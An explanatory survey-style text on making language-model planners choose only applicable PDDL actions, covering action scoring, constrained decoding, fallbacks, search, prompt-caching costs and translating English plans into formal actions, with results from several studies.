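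Asking a yes/no question about every ground action would not close this gap. In Blocksworld with ten blocks, at least 190 of the 200 ground actions are inapplicable in any state. A model with an 18 percent error rate would wrongly approve about 34 of them.

Having the model write the program doesn't necessarily help either. Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B to write Python code that encoded each problem and enumerated its states. The model then gave exactly the right list of applicable actions 28 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent when it reasoned in words. Most of the failures they examined, on two related tasks, came from programs that encoded the problem or enumerated its states incorrectly. When a program's enumeration was right, the final answer was always right too. With a correct domain file, a successor generator reads the rules instead of relying on a model to guess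 them.

The strongest commercial models, which Huang and colleagues did not test, probably do much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans for 245 difficult tasks, which required getting long series of preconditions right. But even rare errors add up over a plan. If a model's list is correct 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, all 50 lists in a 50-step plan are correct only about 61 percent of the time.

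Training examples can reduce the errors but not eliminate them. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) had DeepSeek V3 find paths through a grid of 64 cells divided into two rooms. They prompted the model to write its reasoning as if it were running a program. One function in the program returned the possible moves from a cell, but the prompt described it without giving its code, so the model had to work out the moves itself. With this format alone, 40 percent of its paths obeyed the rules. They then ran the model on 60 training problems, used a program to find the first mistake in each, and added the corrected function outputs to the prompt. This raised the share of valid paths to 89 percent, compared with 59 percent for the best alternative method. The other 11 percent left the grid or went through a wall, which a few lines of ordinary code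 would have prevented.

### Three ways to force a choice

Once the program has the list, the easiest way to get a choice is to number the actions and ask the model for a number. At the start of the ferry task, the prompt would show three options: board(c1, l1), board(c2, l1) and sail(l1, l2). The model replies with 1, 2 or 3, and the program looks up the action. This works with any chatbot and avoids misspelled names. However, the model can still answer 4, and even if it has correctly reasoned that the ferry should take c1, it may answer 2 instead of 1. The program cannot detect the second mistake, because both 1 and 2 stand for applicable actions.

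A program can instead score every option and let the model write nothing at all. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If x is the prompt and an action a consists of the tokens w₁, …, wₙ, the probability of the whole action is the product

P(a | x) = P(w₁ | x) · P(w₂ | x, w₁) · … · P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The program computes this for each action on the list and picks the action with the highest value. No parsing is necessary, and the result is always on the list.

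The product favors short actions, because every additional token multiplies it by a number below one. The usual correction is to average the logarithms:

score(a) = (1/n) · log P(a | x)

*VIPER* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) scores the possible actions of an agent that does simulated household tasks, but its formula divides the product of the token probabilities, rather than the logarithm of that product, by the number of tokens. This strengthens the preference for short actions. The table compares the three rules on two invented actions, one with two tokens of probability 0.5 each and one with four tokens of probability 0.6 each. For the averaged logarithm, it shows the corresponding probability per token.

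| Rule | Two tokens at 0.5 | Four tokens at 0.6 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.25 | 0.13 | Short action |
| Product divided by length | 0.125 | 0.032 | Short action |
| Averaged logarithm | 0.5 | 0.6 | Long action |

Averaging is also biased, in favour of long names whose last tokens are almost fully predictable from the first ones. Those tokens raise the average whether or not the action is a good idea. Giving every action a name of the same length avoids both problems.

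Scoring also requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide, and the model has to process every option. Aissi and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier agent, RL4VLM, which sees the possible actions in its prompt but writes its answer freely. They report better results, though the two agents also differ in how they process images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring. (SayCan, a robot system, combines scores like these with learned estimates of what the robot can do.)

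The third method is masking, also called constrained decoding. Before the model writes each token, the program sets to zero the probability of every token that cannot lead to a listed action. At the start of the ferry task, the answer can begin only with "board" or "sail". After "board", the model can choose c1 or c2, and then the rest of the action is fixed. The same technique can force a model to write grammatical PDDL, but here it permits only the actions on the current list.

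Masking and scoring can select different actions from the same list. Suppose the model gives board(c1, l1) and board(c2, l1) a probability of 0.3 each and sail(l1, l2) a probability of 0.4. Scoring selects sail(l1, l2). With masking, a model that always takes the most likely next token starts with "board", which has a combined probability of 0.6, and can then no longer produce the sail action.

A mask also hides errors. If the model's most likely answer is "board both cars", the mask may make the model output board(c1, l1) instead, which looks like a deliberate choice. A program can record how much probability the mask removed at each token. A large amount suggests that the model would have written something else without the mask.

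*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model an additional output for each action, so the model doesn't have to spell actions out. The model first reasons in ordinary language and can then switch to an external tool, such as a calculator. While a tool is active, the program assigns probabilities only to that tool's actions. Each action is a single unit, so its length doesn't matter, and the restriction doesn't affect the reasoning before the switch. However, the new outputs require training, and the permitted actions depend only on which tool is active, not on whether their preconditions hold.

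### When the answer is not on the list

Scoring and masking always return a listed action, but an answer in free text or as a number may not. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a parser turns the model's text into an action or, if it can't, into a symbol meaning that the model has abstained. After an abstention, the surrounding software asks again or takes a default action.

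Asking again leaves the decision with the model. If one answer in five is unusable and the failures are independent, three attempts in a row fail less than 1 percent of the time. But a model may repeat the same mistake. In a travel-planning study by Xie and colleagues, cited by Kokel and colleagues, more than 30 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's failed plans got stuck because the model kept repeating an action after being told it was invalid. A program therefore needs a limit on retries and a rule for what to do when it reaches that limit.

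When a model proposes an invalid action, the safest rule is to stop and count the attempt as a failure. Other rules keep the run going by choosing an action for the model. In LMPlan, Chen and colleagues choose an applicable action at random. A baseline that Hirsch and colleagues tested replaced each invalid action with the most similar valid one, but similarly worded actions can mean quite different things. If the model proposes sailing to a place l3 that does not exist, the nearest match may be sail(l1, l2). With this method, CodeLlama solved between 3 and 33 percent of the simple tasks, depending on the domain.

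Such a rule can make a model look better than it is. Hirsch and colleagues found that choosing randomly among applicable actions solved 33 percent of their simple Blocksworld tasks, while GPT-4 Turbo solved 26 percent when it wrote whole plans without any check. With a random fallback, a model that never gave a readable answer would therefore have scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo.

For this reason, a study should report how many steps the fallback decided and how well the fallback does on its own. Even if each step has only a 2 percent chance of going to the fallback, independent of the other steps, about 64 percent of 50-step plans will contain at least one action that the model did not choose. The study should also report the number of retries, because each one is another model call.

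### SimPlan: a small model that ranks the list

Hirsch and colleagues built a planner, SimPlan, in which the language model only ranks applicable actions. Fast Downward, a widely used planning program, supplies the current state and the list of applicable actions. The ranking model is the encoder of Flan-T5 base, which is far smaller than the chatbots in their other tests.

The encoder turns the state and goal into one vector per token, q₁, q₂, and so on, and separately turns each action into vectors a₁, a₂, and so on. To score an action, the program finds the most similar action vector for each vector of the state and goal, and adds up these similarities:

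score = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, aⱼ)

Since an action's vectors do not depend on the state, the program can compute them once and reuse them throughout the search.

The researchers trained a model for each domain on 100 small tasks that the LAMA planner had solved. They shuffled the object names in 100 ways per task so the model could not learn to prefer, say, block b1. Training also included wrong actions that closely resembled the right one, such as debark instead of board, or sail(l2, l1) instead of sail(l1, l2).

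SimPlan does not simply take the top-ranked action each time. It uses the rankings to guide a greedy best-first search, so it can return to an earlier state. The cost of a partial plan with n actions is the average

cost = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, G)

where G is the goal. Averaging keeps the search from preferring a plan merely because it is short, just as it does for tokens within an action.

On new tasks as small as those in training, SimPlan solved everything in all five domains. The harder tasks had several times as many objects, and there the results varied:

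| Domain | SimPlan | Search that counts achieved goals | GPT-4 Turbo writing whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Grippers (a robot carrying balls) | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Minigrid (locked doors) | 86% | 22% | 8% |
| Blocksworld | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Depots (trucks and stacked crates) | 12% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two domains, the language model added almost nothing, since counting achieved goals worked nearly as well. Its ranking helped most where the order of the goals matters, as when doors block the way to other doors. The researchers removed the test tasks that LAMA could not solve, so SimPlan did not extend what classical planners can do.

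Hirsch and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the updates to the current state, average success on the harder tasks in Blocksworld, ferry and Minigrid fell from 81 to 21 percent, with success in Blocksworld and ferry falling to zero. Without the shuffled names, the average was 19 percent. Leaving out the deliberately similar wrong actions reduced the average only to 71 percent.

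### Long lists

The list of applicable actions can be longer than in Blocksworld. With 20 cars and 10 places, the ferry task has at most 29 applicable actions, because the ferry can board any of the 20 cars at its location or sail to any of nine other places. But if a company has 100 trucks and 100 depots, and any truck can drive to any other depot, every state has 9,900 applicable driving actions. At ten tokens each, the list alone would take 99,000 tokens of the prompt at every step.

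Listing the applicable actions in a prompt also puts them in an order, which the set itself doesn't have. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that a language model's choice depends on the order and format of its prompt, even when the information stays the same. If a program always sorts actions alphabetically, the model may favor board over sail only because board comes first. Shuffling the list at each step prevents a constant bias toward the same action, and asking several times with different orders shows whether the choice is stable. SimPlan avoids the problem because it encodes each action separately. Scoring by token probabilities also avoids it if the prompt does not contain the list.

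Merging actions that have the same effects can shorten the list without losing any useful plans. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of introduce(a, b, c), in which b introduces a to c. If a and c have 20 friends in common, there are 20 applicable actions that all lead to the same state. Their planner keeps one, which is harmless as long as the user doesn't care who makes the introduction.

Another way is to split the choice into two stages. The model first chooses between boarding and sailing, and is then given only the cars that can board or the places the ferry can reach. The options at both stages come from the list, so the finished action is applicable. The prompts are shorter, but each step of the plan takes two model calls, and the model has to choose a kind of action before it is given the specific actions.

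A program can also rank the actions with a small model like SimPlan's and show the large model only the top ten. Every choice remains executable, but the top ten may leave out an action that every plan needs, such as sail(l2, l1) in the ferry task. Adding an option to see the next ten keeps all plans available but requires another call each time the model uses it.

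## What choosing one action at a time costs

Choosing from a correct list of applicable actions prevents impossible moves, but a model can keep making possible ones without ever reaching the goal. The model also has to run again for every step, usually with a longer prompt each time. Searching over the listed actions corrects most bad choices, and having the model write a program once avoids most of the calls to the model.

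### Loops

The simplest failure is going in circles, such as sailing a ferry back and forth without a car. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) treats invalid actions and action loops as separate failures, and a list of applicable actions prevents only the first. The agent in *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) scores only applicable actions but still returns to states it has already visited. When that happens, the system briefly calls on a language model for help.

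An agent that sees only the current state and always makes the same choice in the same state can never leave a loop. If it returns to a state, it will endlessly repeat the actions it took since its first visit. The ferry task has 16 reachable states, so such an agent either reaches the goal within 15 actions or never reaches it.

A model that sees its history, or chooses with some randomness, can break out of a loop, but perhaps too late. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model trying to open a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox eventually escaped its loops, but often only after it had used up its allowed moves. The researchers point out that trying to move a stuck joint changed nothing, so the model saw the same situation again and had no new reason to try something else. A list of applicable actions would rule out moving the stuck joint, but it wouldn't prevent a loop of moves that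 all work.

A program can watch for loops, but how well it detects them depends on what it compares. *M-Plan* (2026) gives an agent a hint when it repeats itself. In household and shopping simulations, any repeated action triggers a hint. In PDDL tasks, where good plans often repeat actions, only an invalid action or an immediate repeat does. Neither rule is ideal for the ferry problem. The seven-step plan contains sail(l1, l2) twice, so the first rule would trigger a hint during a perfect plan. The second rule would never be triggered by actions chosen from the list, even if the agent were looping, because every listed action is valid and every ferry action removes one of its own preconditions, so it cannot be applicable twice in a row.

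Comparing states works better because a shortest plan never visits the same state twice. If it did, removing the actions between the two visits would make it shorter. A repeated state is therefore always a detour, though a harmless one if the agent then does something different.

### Dead ends

In the ferry task, every action can be undone. The ferry can unload a car it has just loaded and sail back to where it came from, so a bad choice wastes steps but never makes the goal unreachable.

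In Sokoban, some mistakes can't be undone. The worker can push crates but not pull them, and has to stand behind a crate to push it. A crate in the top left corner can't be moved, because the worker would have to stand inside the left wall to push it right or inside the upper wall to push it down. Unless the crate belongs in that corner, the task can no longer be solved.

The list of applicable actions doesn't show this, because the worker can still walk around and push other crates, so the list never becomes empty. A simple test could remove pushes into corners, but other dead ends involve several crates and are harder to detect. In general, deciding whether a state is a dead end means deciding whether the task has a plan from that state, which is the same PSPACE-complete problem that planners face.

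### Short-sighted choices and early stops

A model may also choose an action that looks best now but makes the goal harder to reach. Suppose blocks a, b and c are on a table, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c. Stacking a on b achieves half the goal in two actions, but b can't move with a on top of it. An agent that won't undo an achieved goal will never take a off. It can only keep picking up c and putting it down, on a or on the table, so it loops. Stacking b on c first would have solved the task in four actions.

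Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that choosing actions by their immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. For any fixed scoring rule that prefers action a to action b in some state, one can build a task in which a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward as large as one likes, so an agent that follows the scores gets nothing. They also prove that, in some tasks, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best plan, while every agent that relies on immediate scores fails.

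These are worst-case results, and the proof fixes the scores before building the task. A language model that reads the rules can score the same action differently when the rules change, so the proof doesn't show that such a model must fail. Looking one step ahead doesn't help avoid a trap five steps away.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that early mistakes matter a great deal. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts that always contained a path to the answer. Choosing greedily worked as well as looking ahead when they forced a correct first move, but every method failed when they forced a tempting but wrong one.

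Finally, an agent can stop too early because it thinks it has finished or because it thinks the task is impossible. A program that compares each state with a formal goal prevents the first mistake but not the second, since a state that does not satisfy the goal may still be one action away from it.

### Searching over the listed actions

A search keeps several partial plans instead of committing to one, which deals with each of these failures:

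| Failure | What a search does |
|---|---|
| Looping | Ignores states it has already seen |
| Dead end | Returns to an earlier state and tries another action |
| Short-sighted choice | Tries the less attractive action later |
| Stopping before the goal | Tests each new state against the formal goal |
| Giving up on a solvable task | Continues until it finds a plan or runs out of states |

All this has to happen in a simulation, before anyone carries out the plan, because a real worker who has pushed a crate into a corner cannot return to an earlier state.

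In greedy best-first search, a language model can score the states, and the search examines the best-scoring one next. It keeps the other states found so far in a queue so that it can return to them if that one doesn't lead to the goal.

In the ferry task, the first round adds three states to the queue: c1 on the ferry, c2 on the ferry, and the empty ferry at l2. If the model wrongly gives the empty ferry the best score, an agent that refused to revisit states would get stuck there. The search can still move on to a state with a car on board, so the mistake wastes only one round.

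A search is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Greedy best-first search is complete if the number of states is finite and every new state enters the queue, however poor its score. The scores then affect only the order in which states are explored, so even with a terrible model the search eventually finds a plan if one exists. Chen and colleagues ensure this by replacing any infinite estimate of the remaining distance, which would mark a state as hopeless, with a large finite number, so that the state goes to the back of the queue but stays in it.

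With 20 cars and 10 places, the ferry task has about 3 × 10²¹ reachable states, so in practice a search still needs good scores. If a language model has to score each state during the search, it may also need many more calls than a single run would. SimPlan limits the computation by using a small model, but Hirsch and colleagues still report that it is notably less efficient than traditional planners.

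Search helped in Sokoban, where the action-choosing programs in LMPlan solved none of the 90 tasks when each choice was final. A search guided by model-written programs that estimate the distance to the goal solved 32. A combined search, which alternated between a queue ordered by these estimates and a queue of states suggested by the action-choosing programs, solved 34, and LAMA solved 40. But over all ten domains, the combined search solved only 424 of 900 tasks within the time limit, compared with 563 for the action-choosing programs without search. When Chen and colleagues used small training tasks to decide for each domain whether to search, the total rose to 630.

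### When the model prunes the list

Ranking the applicable actions preserves completeness, but deleting some of them may not. Beam search, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the best partial plans. Wang and colleagues prove that, however large that number is, there is a task in which the search discards the only good plan after its first action because too many alternatives rank above it.

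*On the Roles of LLMs in Planning* (Zhuo, Chen and Pan, 2024) tests both ranking and deleting in a planner called Graphplan. Graphplan builds a planning graph of alternating fact and action layers. The first layer contains the facts of the initial state. The next contains every action whose preconditions appear in the first, and the one after that contains all the facts those actions could produce. The layers continue until all the goal facts appear. A layer can contain facts that cannot all be true at once. After one layer of ferry actions, for example, the graph contains both on(c1) and on(c2), although the ferry has room for only one car. Graphplan therefore searches backward from the goal for a set of actions that do not conflict.

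Zhuo and colleagues used a language model at two points. While the graph was growing, the model selected a small subset of the possible actions for each layer, and the planner dropped the rest. During the backward search, the model sorted the candidates so that the planner would try promising ones first. With GPT-4, the number of steps in the backward search fell enormously:

| Domain | Plain Graphplan | Sorting only | Pruning only | Both |
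|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 1,261,250 | 1,226 | 85 | 59 |
| Blocksworld | 1,205,223 | 83,129 | 7,272 | 4,572 |
| Gripper | 8,486,698 | 4,850,376 | 11,294 | 6,839 |
| Movie | 10,869,160 | 975,163 | 1,211,830 | 975,163 |

Pruning usually saved more than sorting, but it can make a task unsolvable. If a model always drops sail(l2, l1) because the ferry is empty, the second car can never cross. Zhuo and colleagues saw GPT-4 delete necessary actions too, especially in deeper layers, where the prompts were longer. The counts in the table cover only solved tasks, so they leave out runs that failed for this reason.

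Pruning with a weaker model greatly reduced the number of tasks solved. In a domain about scheduling production orders, plain Graphplan solved all ten tasks, but the version with GPT-3.5 choosing the actions solved only two. In a satellite domain, plain Graphplan solved nine and the GPT-3.5 version solved one. The version with GPT-4 solved every task in all ten domains, but its advantage over plain Graphplan is hard to interpret because the researchers had randomly removed preconditions and effects from some of the domain files.

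To try to restore completeness, Zhuo and colleagues reduce the probability of pruning each round, from κ to κ², κ³ and so on. If κ is 0.5, it falls to about 0.1 percent by the tenth round. Losing a necessary action becomes less likely, but the risk never reaches zero, and the algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds. A final search with no pruning and no depth limit would guarantee completeness, but it could take as long as plain Graphplan.

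### Fifty calls and a growing history

Even when every choice is good, choosing one action at a time requires many calls. Each call usually includes the task description and everything that has happened so far. Let P be the number of tokens in the first prompt, d the number that each step adds, and n the number of steps. Call k then sends P + (k − 1)d tokens, and all n calls together send

nP + d · n(n − 1)/2

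With a 2,000-token prompt, 100 tokens added per step and 50 steps, this comes to 100,000 + 122,500 = 222,500 input tokens. Asking for the whole plan at once takes a single 2,000-token prompt, so the same number of input tokens would cover 111 attempts. The second term grows with the square of the plan's length, so a 200-step plan would need 2,390,000 tokens, almost eleven times as many for four times the steps. If the model reasons at length before each action, it also uses more output tokens.

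Prompt caching reduces the price. The provider saves its processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt starts with the same tokens. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing a token for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back costs 0.1 times that price for most models, 0.05 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the input price to store tokens with its recent models, and 0.1 or 0.05 times to read them.

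In the 50-step example, each call after the first reads the previous prompt from the cache and stores 100 new tokens. Together, the 50 calls read 215,600 tokens from the cache and store 6,900. The table converts both totals to the equivalent number of tokens at the normal input price.

| Method | Equivalent input tokens |
|---|---|
| One call for the whole plan | 2,000 |
| 50 calls without caching | 222,500 |
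| 50 calls, cached tokens at 0.1 times the price | 30,185 |
| 50 calls, cached tokens at 0.05 times the price | 19,405 |
| 50 calls, cached tokens at 0.025 times the price | 14,015 |
| 50 calls, storing every prompt but never reusing it | 278,125 |

Caching removes most of the extra cost, but the input for 50 calls still costs at least seven times as much as the input for one. The calls also have to run one after another, because each prompt depends on the previous answer.

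Short prompts may not qualify for caching. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, caches only prefixes of at least 4,096 tokens, so the first 21 calls in the example would be billed at the full price. The total would be 86,885 instead of 30,185.

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from caching on agents that search the web to answer research questions. With 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions, the best caching method for each of four models cut costs by 41 to 80 percent. The wait for the first token fell by only 6 to 31 percent.

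A developer can easily make the mistake in the last row of the table, which is to put the current state or the list of applicable actions at the top of the prompt. The first tokens then change at every step, and the cache is useless. The cache keeps working if the program adds new information at the end and leaves the earlier text unchanged. The program can safely shuffle each new list to avoid a bias toward the first option, but reshuffling an old list breaks the cache from that list onward.

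Such mistakes are easy to miss because the agent still works. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular agent programs. Of these, 108 produced no error message, only higher costs and slower answers. One program rebuilt its instructions in a different form at each turn, which raised its costs by about 75 percent.

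A developer can also leave out the history, since in classical planning the current state contains everything needed to choose the next action. If each call contains the fixed 2,000 tokens and 100 tokens about the current state, the 50 calls send 105,000 tokens. With caching at 0.1 times the normal price, they cost as much as 17,300 tokens at the normal price. But without the history, the model cannot detect that it has returned to an earlier state, so the surrounding program has to check for loops.

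### PyPDDLEngine: 102 Blocksworld tasks

In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (2026), Göbel, Lorang and colleagues tested what a language model gains from acting step by step. They built PyPDDLEngine, a simulator with seven tools that let the model load a task, look up the current state, list the applicable actions, execute one action, return to the start, review its past actions and check a complete plan.

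The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, 102 Blocksworld tasks from planning competitions, with 180 seconds for each. In the direct method, the model wrote a whole plan. If a checker rejected the plan, the model started again without feedback on what had gone wrong. In the stepwise method, it used the simulator. The researchers also ran two versions of Fast Downward, one that stopped at its first plan and one that kept looking for shorter plans, and both versions solved the same tasks.

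| Method | Solved | Out of time | Gave up | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with retries | 65 | 37 | 0 | 28,488 | 44,705 |
| Stepwise | 68 | 28 | 6 | 169,864 | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 | 15 | 0 | – | – |

The stepwise method solved three more tasks than the direct one but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Over the whole test, it used about 14.4 million more tokens, or 4.8 million for each additional task solved. Caching could make the gap in price smaller than the gap in tokens, because much of a stepwise run is usually repeated history.

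The three extra solutions could easily be due to chance, since the researchers ran each task only once. The advantage also varied with difficulty. Among ten of the harder tasks, the direct method solved five and the stepwise method two. Of the 15 tasks that Fast Downward could not solve in time, the direct method solved two and the stepwise method four, including one that needed a plan of 186 actions.

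The model gave up on six tasks, declaring them unsolvable, but all six had solutions. The direct method solved four of them. The other two must also have been solvable, since any possible arrangement of blocks can be turned into any other by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block.

Göbel and colleagues argue that the simulator's feedback was too weak to help much. A failed software test shows a programmer that something is wrong and often where. The simulator only confirmed that an action was possible and reported whether the goal had been reached, not whether the model was getting closer. The researchers suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal. The stepwise plans were also no shorter than the direct ones. On the 49 tasks that every method solved, both kinds were mostly shorter than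 Fast Downward's, which the researchers take as a hint that the model was reproducing solutions from its training.

In this study, the list of applicable actions was an optional tool. The model could try an action without consulting it, so the study did not test restricting the model to listed actions. If an action was impossible, the simulator reported a failure and the model could try something else. Always supplying the list and accepting only actions on it would have prevented these failed attempts, but it would not have shown which action brought the model closer to the goal.

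### Writing the policy once

A language model can avoid a call at every step by writing a policy, a program that chooses an action for any state of any task in a domain. A policy for the ferry needs only four rules:

1. If the car on board has reached its destination, unload it.
2. If there is any other car on board, sail to its destination.
3. If a car at the ferry's location belongs somewhere else, board it.
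4. Otherwise, sail to a place where such a car is waiting.

On the example task, these rules produce the seven-step plan. They work for any number of cars without calling a language model, and they take at most four actions per car, so 20 cars need at most 80 actions. They cannot loop, because every car they unload is at its destination and stays there.

LMPlan obtains such programs automatically. Chen and colleagues gave three models the domain file, two small tasks, and a sample program for another domain. The models wrote ten programs each, and the researchers kept the one that did best on ten small training tasks. This took 30 calls per domain. Having a model choose each action would take 50 calls for a single 50-step plan, and 4,500 for 90 tasks of that length. Each call to DeepSeek-R1 cost less than one cent.

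Chen and colleagues prove that every plan the policies return is valid according to the PDDL files, so they call the policies sound. A policy may still return no plan, and a mistake in its rules can affect every task in the domain.

A sound policy may also return a very long plan. For several delivery tasks, the programs' plans had up to 100 times the plan cost of LAMA's. In domains where every action can be undone, a policy that occasionally takes a random action will eventually reach the goal, because random steps can lead from any state to any other, but Chen and colleagues warn that its plans would be extremely poor.

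## Translating a model's sentences into formal actions

In plan translation, a language model writes the whole plan at once in ordinary English, which avoids a separate call for every step. A second component then turns each sentence into a formal action. For example, "load c1 onto the ferry at l1" becomes board(c1, l1). The translator can be a set of hand-written rules, a program that looks for the most similar permitted action, or a second language model.

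### Hand-written rules

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, use a rule-based program to translate the model's sentences into actions. They prompt the model to write one action per line and mark the end of the plan, which helps the program ignore any commentary. The program compares each line with a template for each action, or takes the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects. When GPT-4 wrote "unstack the yellow block from on top of the orange block", the program extracted (unstack yellow orange).

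Rules take little compute and always give the same result for the same sentence, but someone has to write them for each domain. They also fail on unexpected wording. For example, "Take c1 across to l2" has one verb but stands for three ferry actions. Valmeekam and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the program cannot extract a plan from it, so a good plan can be marked wrong because of its wording.

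Even a simple rule for turning answers into actions can read the wrong part of the answer. In *MemCtrl* (2026), a study of simulated robots, models gave both the name and the number of each action. One answer named a valid action, picking up a hammer, but gave the wrong number, so the program rejected it. *MemCtrl* reports that the number of valid actions rose significantly when the program read the name instead.

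### Matching by similarity

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* introduced a method that needs no parsing rules. The researchers worked with VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 kinds of action. Combining these with the objects each one allows gave a bank of 47,522 permitted steps, such as "open fridge". A small language model, Sentence-RoBERTa, turned each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions, which the program measures by the cosine of the angle between them:

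cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The planning model, such as GPT-3, proposes several versions of the next step. The program scores how similar each version is to every permitted step in the bank, adds a weighted score for how likely the model was to generate that wording, and picks the permitted step with the highest total. That step replaces the model's wording in the prompt for the next step. If the highest total falls below a threshold, the plan ends. The method therefore calls the planning model at every step.

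Matching made far more plans executable, but human judges considered fewer of them correct:

| Model | Executable before | Executable after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 8% | 73% | 78% | 66% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters) | 18% | 79% | 65% | 55% |

The "after" figures also include the effect of choosing a better example for the prompt. Without matching, but with all the other changes, GPT-3's executability was 36 percent. It was 40 percent when the program translated the plan only after GPT-3 had finished it, so showing the model the permitted steps as it went along helped.

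The bank contains every step that VirtualHome permits, whether or not the step's preconditions currently hold. "Grab milk" is in the bank even while the fridge is closed, so a plan matched to the bank may still not be executable. Correctness fell mainly because the matching handled compound instructions badly, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and because some plans ended too early when VirtualHome had no action close enough to the next step.

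High executability can also come from copying. The small models often repeated the example in the prompt, which was a working plan for a different task. Without any matching, 39 percent of the largest GPT-2 model's plans were executable, five times GPT-3's share, but judges considered only 29 percent of the GPT-2 model's plans correct.

Training improves the plans, but they are still executable more often than they are correct. Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023), in *PLASMA*, trained a model with 11 billion parameters on household plans and translated its steps in the same way. Its plans were 94 percent executable and 44 percent correct. They also tested the earlier GPT-3 planner, which scored 77 percent for executability and 18 percent for correctness. The original study had reported 66 percent for correctness, so scores from different groups of judges are hard to compare.

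### Using the objects in the room

A step can also fail because it names an object that is not there. Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022), in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, extended the method by giving the program a list of the objects in the scene. For each object in a step, the program finds the most similar name in the scene. If several objects share that name, it favors one near the objects used in the previous step. It also penalizes repeating an action on the same object, which helps with tasks like setting a table, where the agent should pick up several plates rather than the same plate several times.

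With GPT-2-large as the planning model, executability rose from 16.4 to 50.8 percent and correctness from 33.3 to 49.0 percent. The new executability figure is 3.1 times the old one, an increase of 210 percent, though Gramopadhye and Szafir describe it as a 310 percent improvement. These results are not comparable with those in the table, because the researchers measured executability as the share of steps that ran before a plan failed, and judged correctness by comparing the final state of the house with the result of a human-written plan.

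Most of the gain came from matching the objects. But the program cannot directly use an object's condition when it chooses a step, so it may still instruct the agent to take milk from a closed fridge.

### Similar words with different meanings

Matching sentences by similarity can select an action that means the opposite of what the model intended. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use embeddings to match a language model's intentions to 378 actions in a multiplayer game. They tested the matching on 100 requests they wrote themselves. A human annotator accepted 87 percent of the matches for conversation, 84 percent for actions a character performs alone, and 63 percent for gestures toward others. These scores may be too high, because the annotator accepted a match between a request to express agreement and the action "Express disagreement/disapproval".

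A similarity threshold catches few of these mistakes. Guo and colleagues substitute a safe default action for any match with a similarity below 0.3. Among the actions a character performs alone, all four wrong matches came from impossible requests, such as flying or breathing fire, but only one fell below the threshold. "Comfort a friend who seems sad" also passed the threshold, matching "Express sadness/disappointment" with a similarity of 0.42.

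The ferry has the same problem, because "sail from l1 to l2" and "sail from l2 to l1" contain the same words. Averaging their word vectors therefore gives both sentences the same embedding. Sentence encoders such as Sentence-RoBERTa take word order into account. When averaged word vectors replaced Sentence-RoBERTa in the VirtualHome experiments, the executability of GPT-3's plans fell from 73 to 47 percent.

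### A second language model as translator

A language model can use word order and context to work out what a sentence means. Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, built a system in which GPT-4o does both the planning and the translating. It works in four stages:

1. GPT-4o writes an English phrase for each predicate and action in the PDDL files, and a program combines these phrases into a description of the task.
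2. GPT-4o reads the description and plans in English.
3. In a separate call, GPT-4o translates each English action into PDDL. The prompt lists every action with its English phrase, the objects in the task, and up to five examples.
4. A simulator based on VAL checks the action.

The translator has to put the objects in the order the PDDL action requires, which may differ from their order in English. In one example from the researchers' prompts, the action lists the new room, then a chair, then the old room, while the English sentence is "move the chair from the old room to the new room". A rule that copied the nouns from left to right would put all three in the wrong positions.

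The researchers tested two ways of writing a whole plan, with and without written reasoning between the actions. They also tested two ways of choosing one action at a time: Act, without reasoning, and ReAct, with reasoning before each action. In both, the simulator replies in English after each action. If the action is impossible, the reply gives the unmet precondition, for example "I cannot board car c2 at l1 because the ferry is not empty." The model can then try something else or ask for a description of the current state. Each attempt can take at most twice as many steps as the plan found by FF, a classical planner.

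The main test had 20 small tasks in each of 13 domains. The table also shows results for the ferry domain alone, including 20 larger tasks from a separate test.

| Method | All 260 tasks | 20 ferry tasks | 20 larger ferry tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in English | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| Whole plan in English, with reasoning | 125 | 12 | 0 |
| Act in English | 174 | 14 | 7 |
| ReAct in English | 194 | 18 | 15 |
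| Whole plan, with fixed templates | 75 | 0 | 0 |
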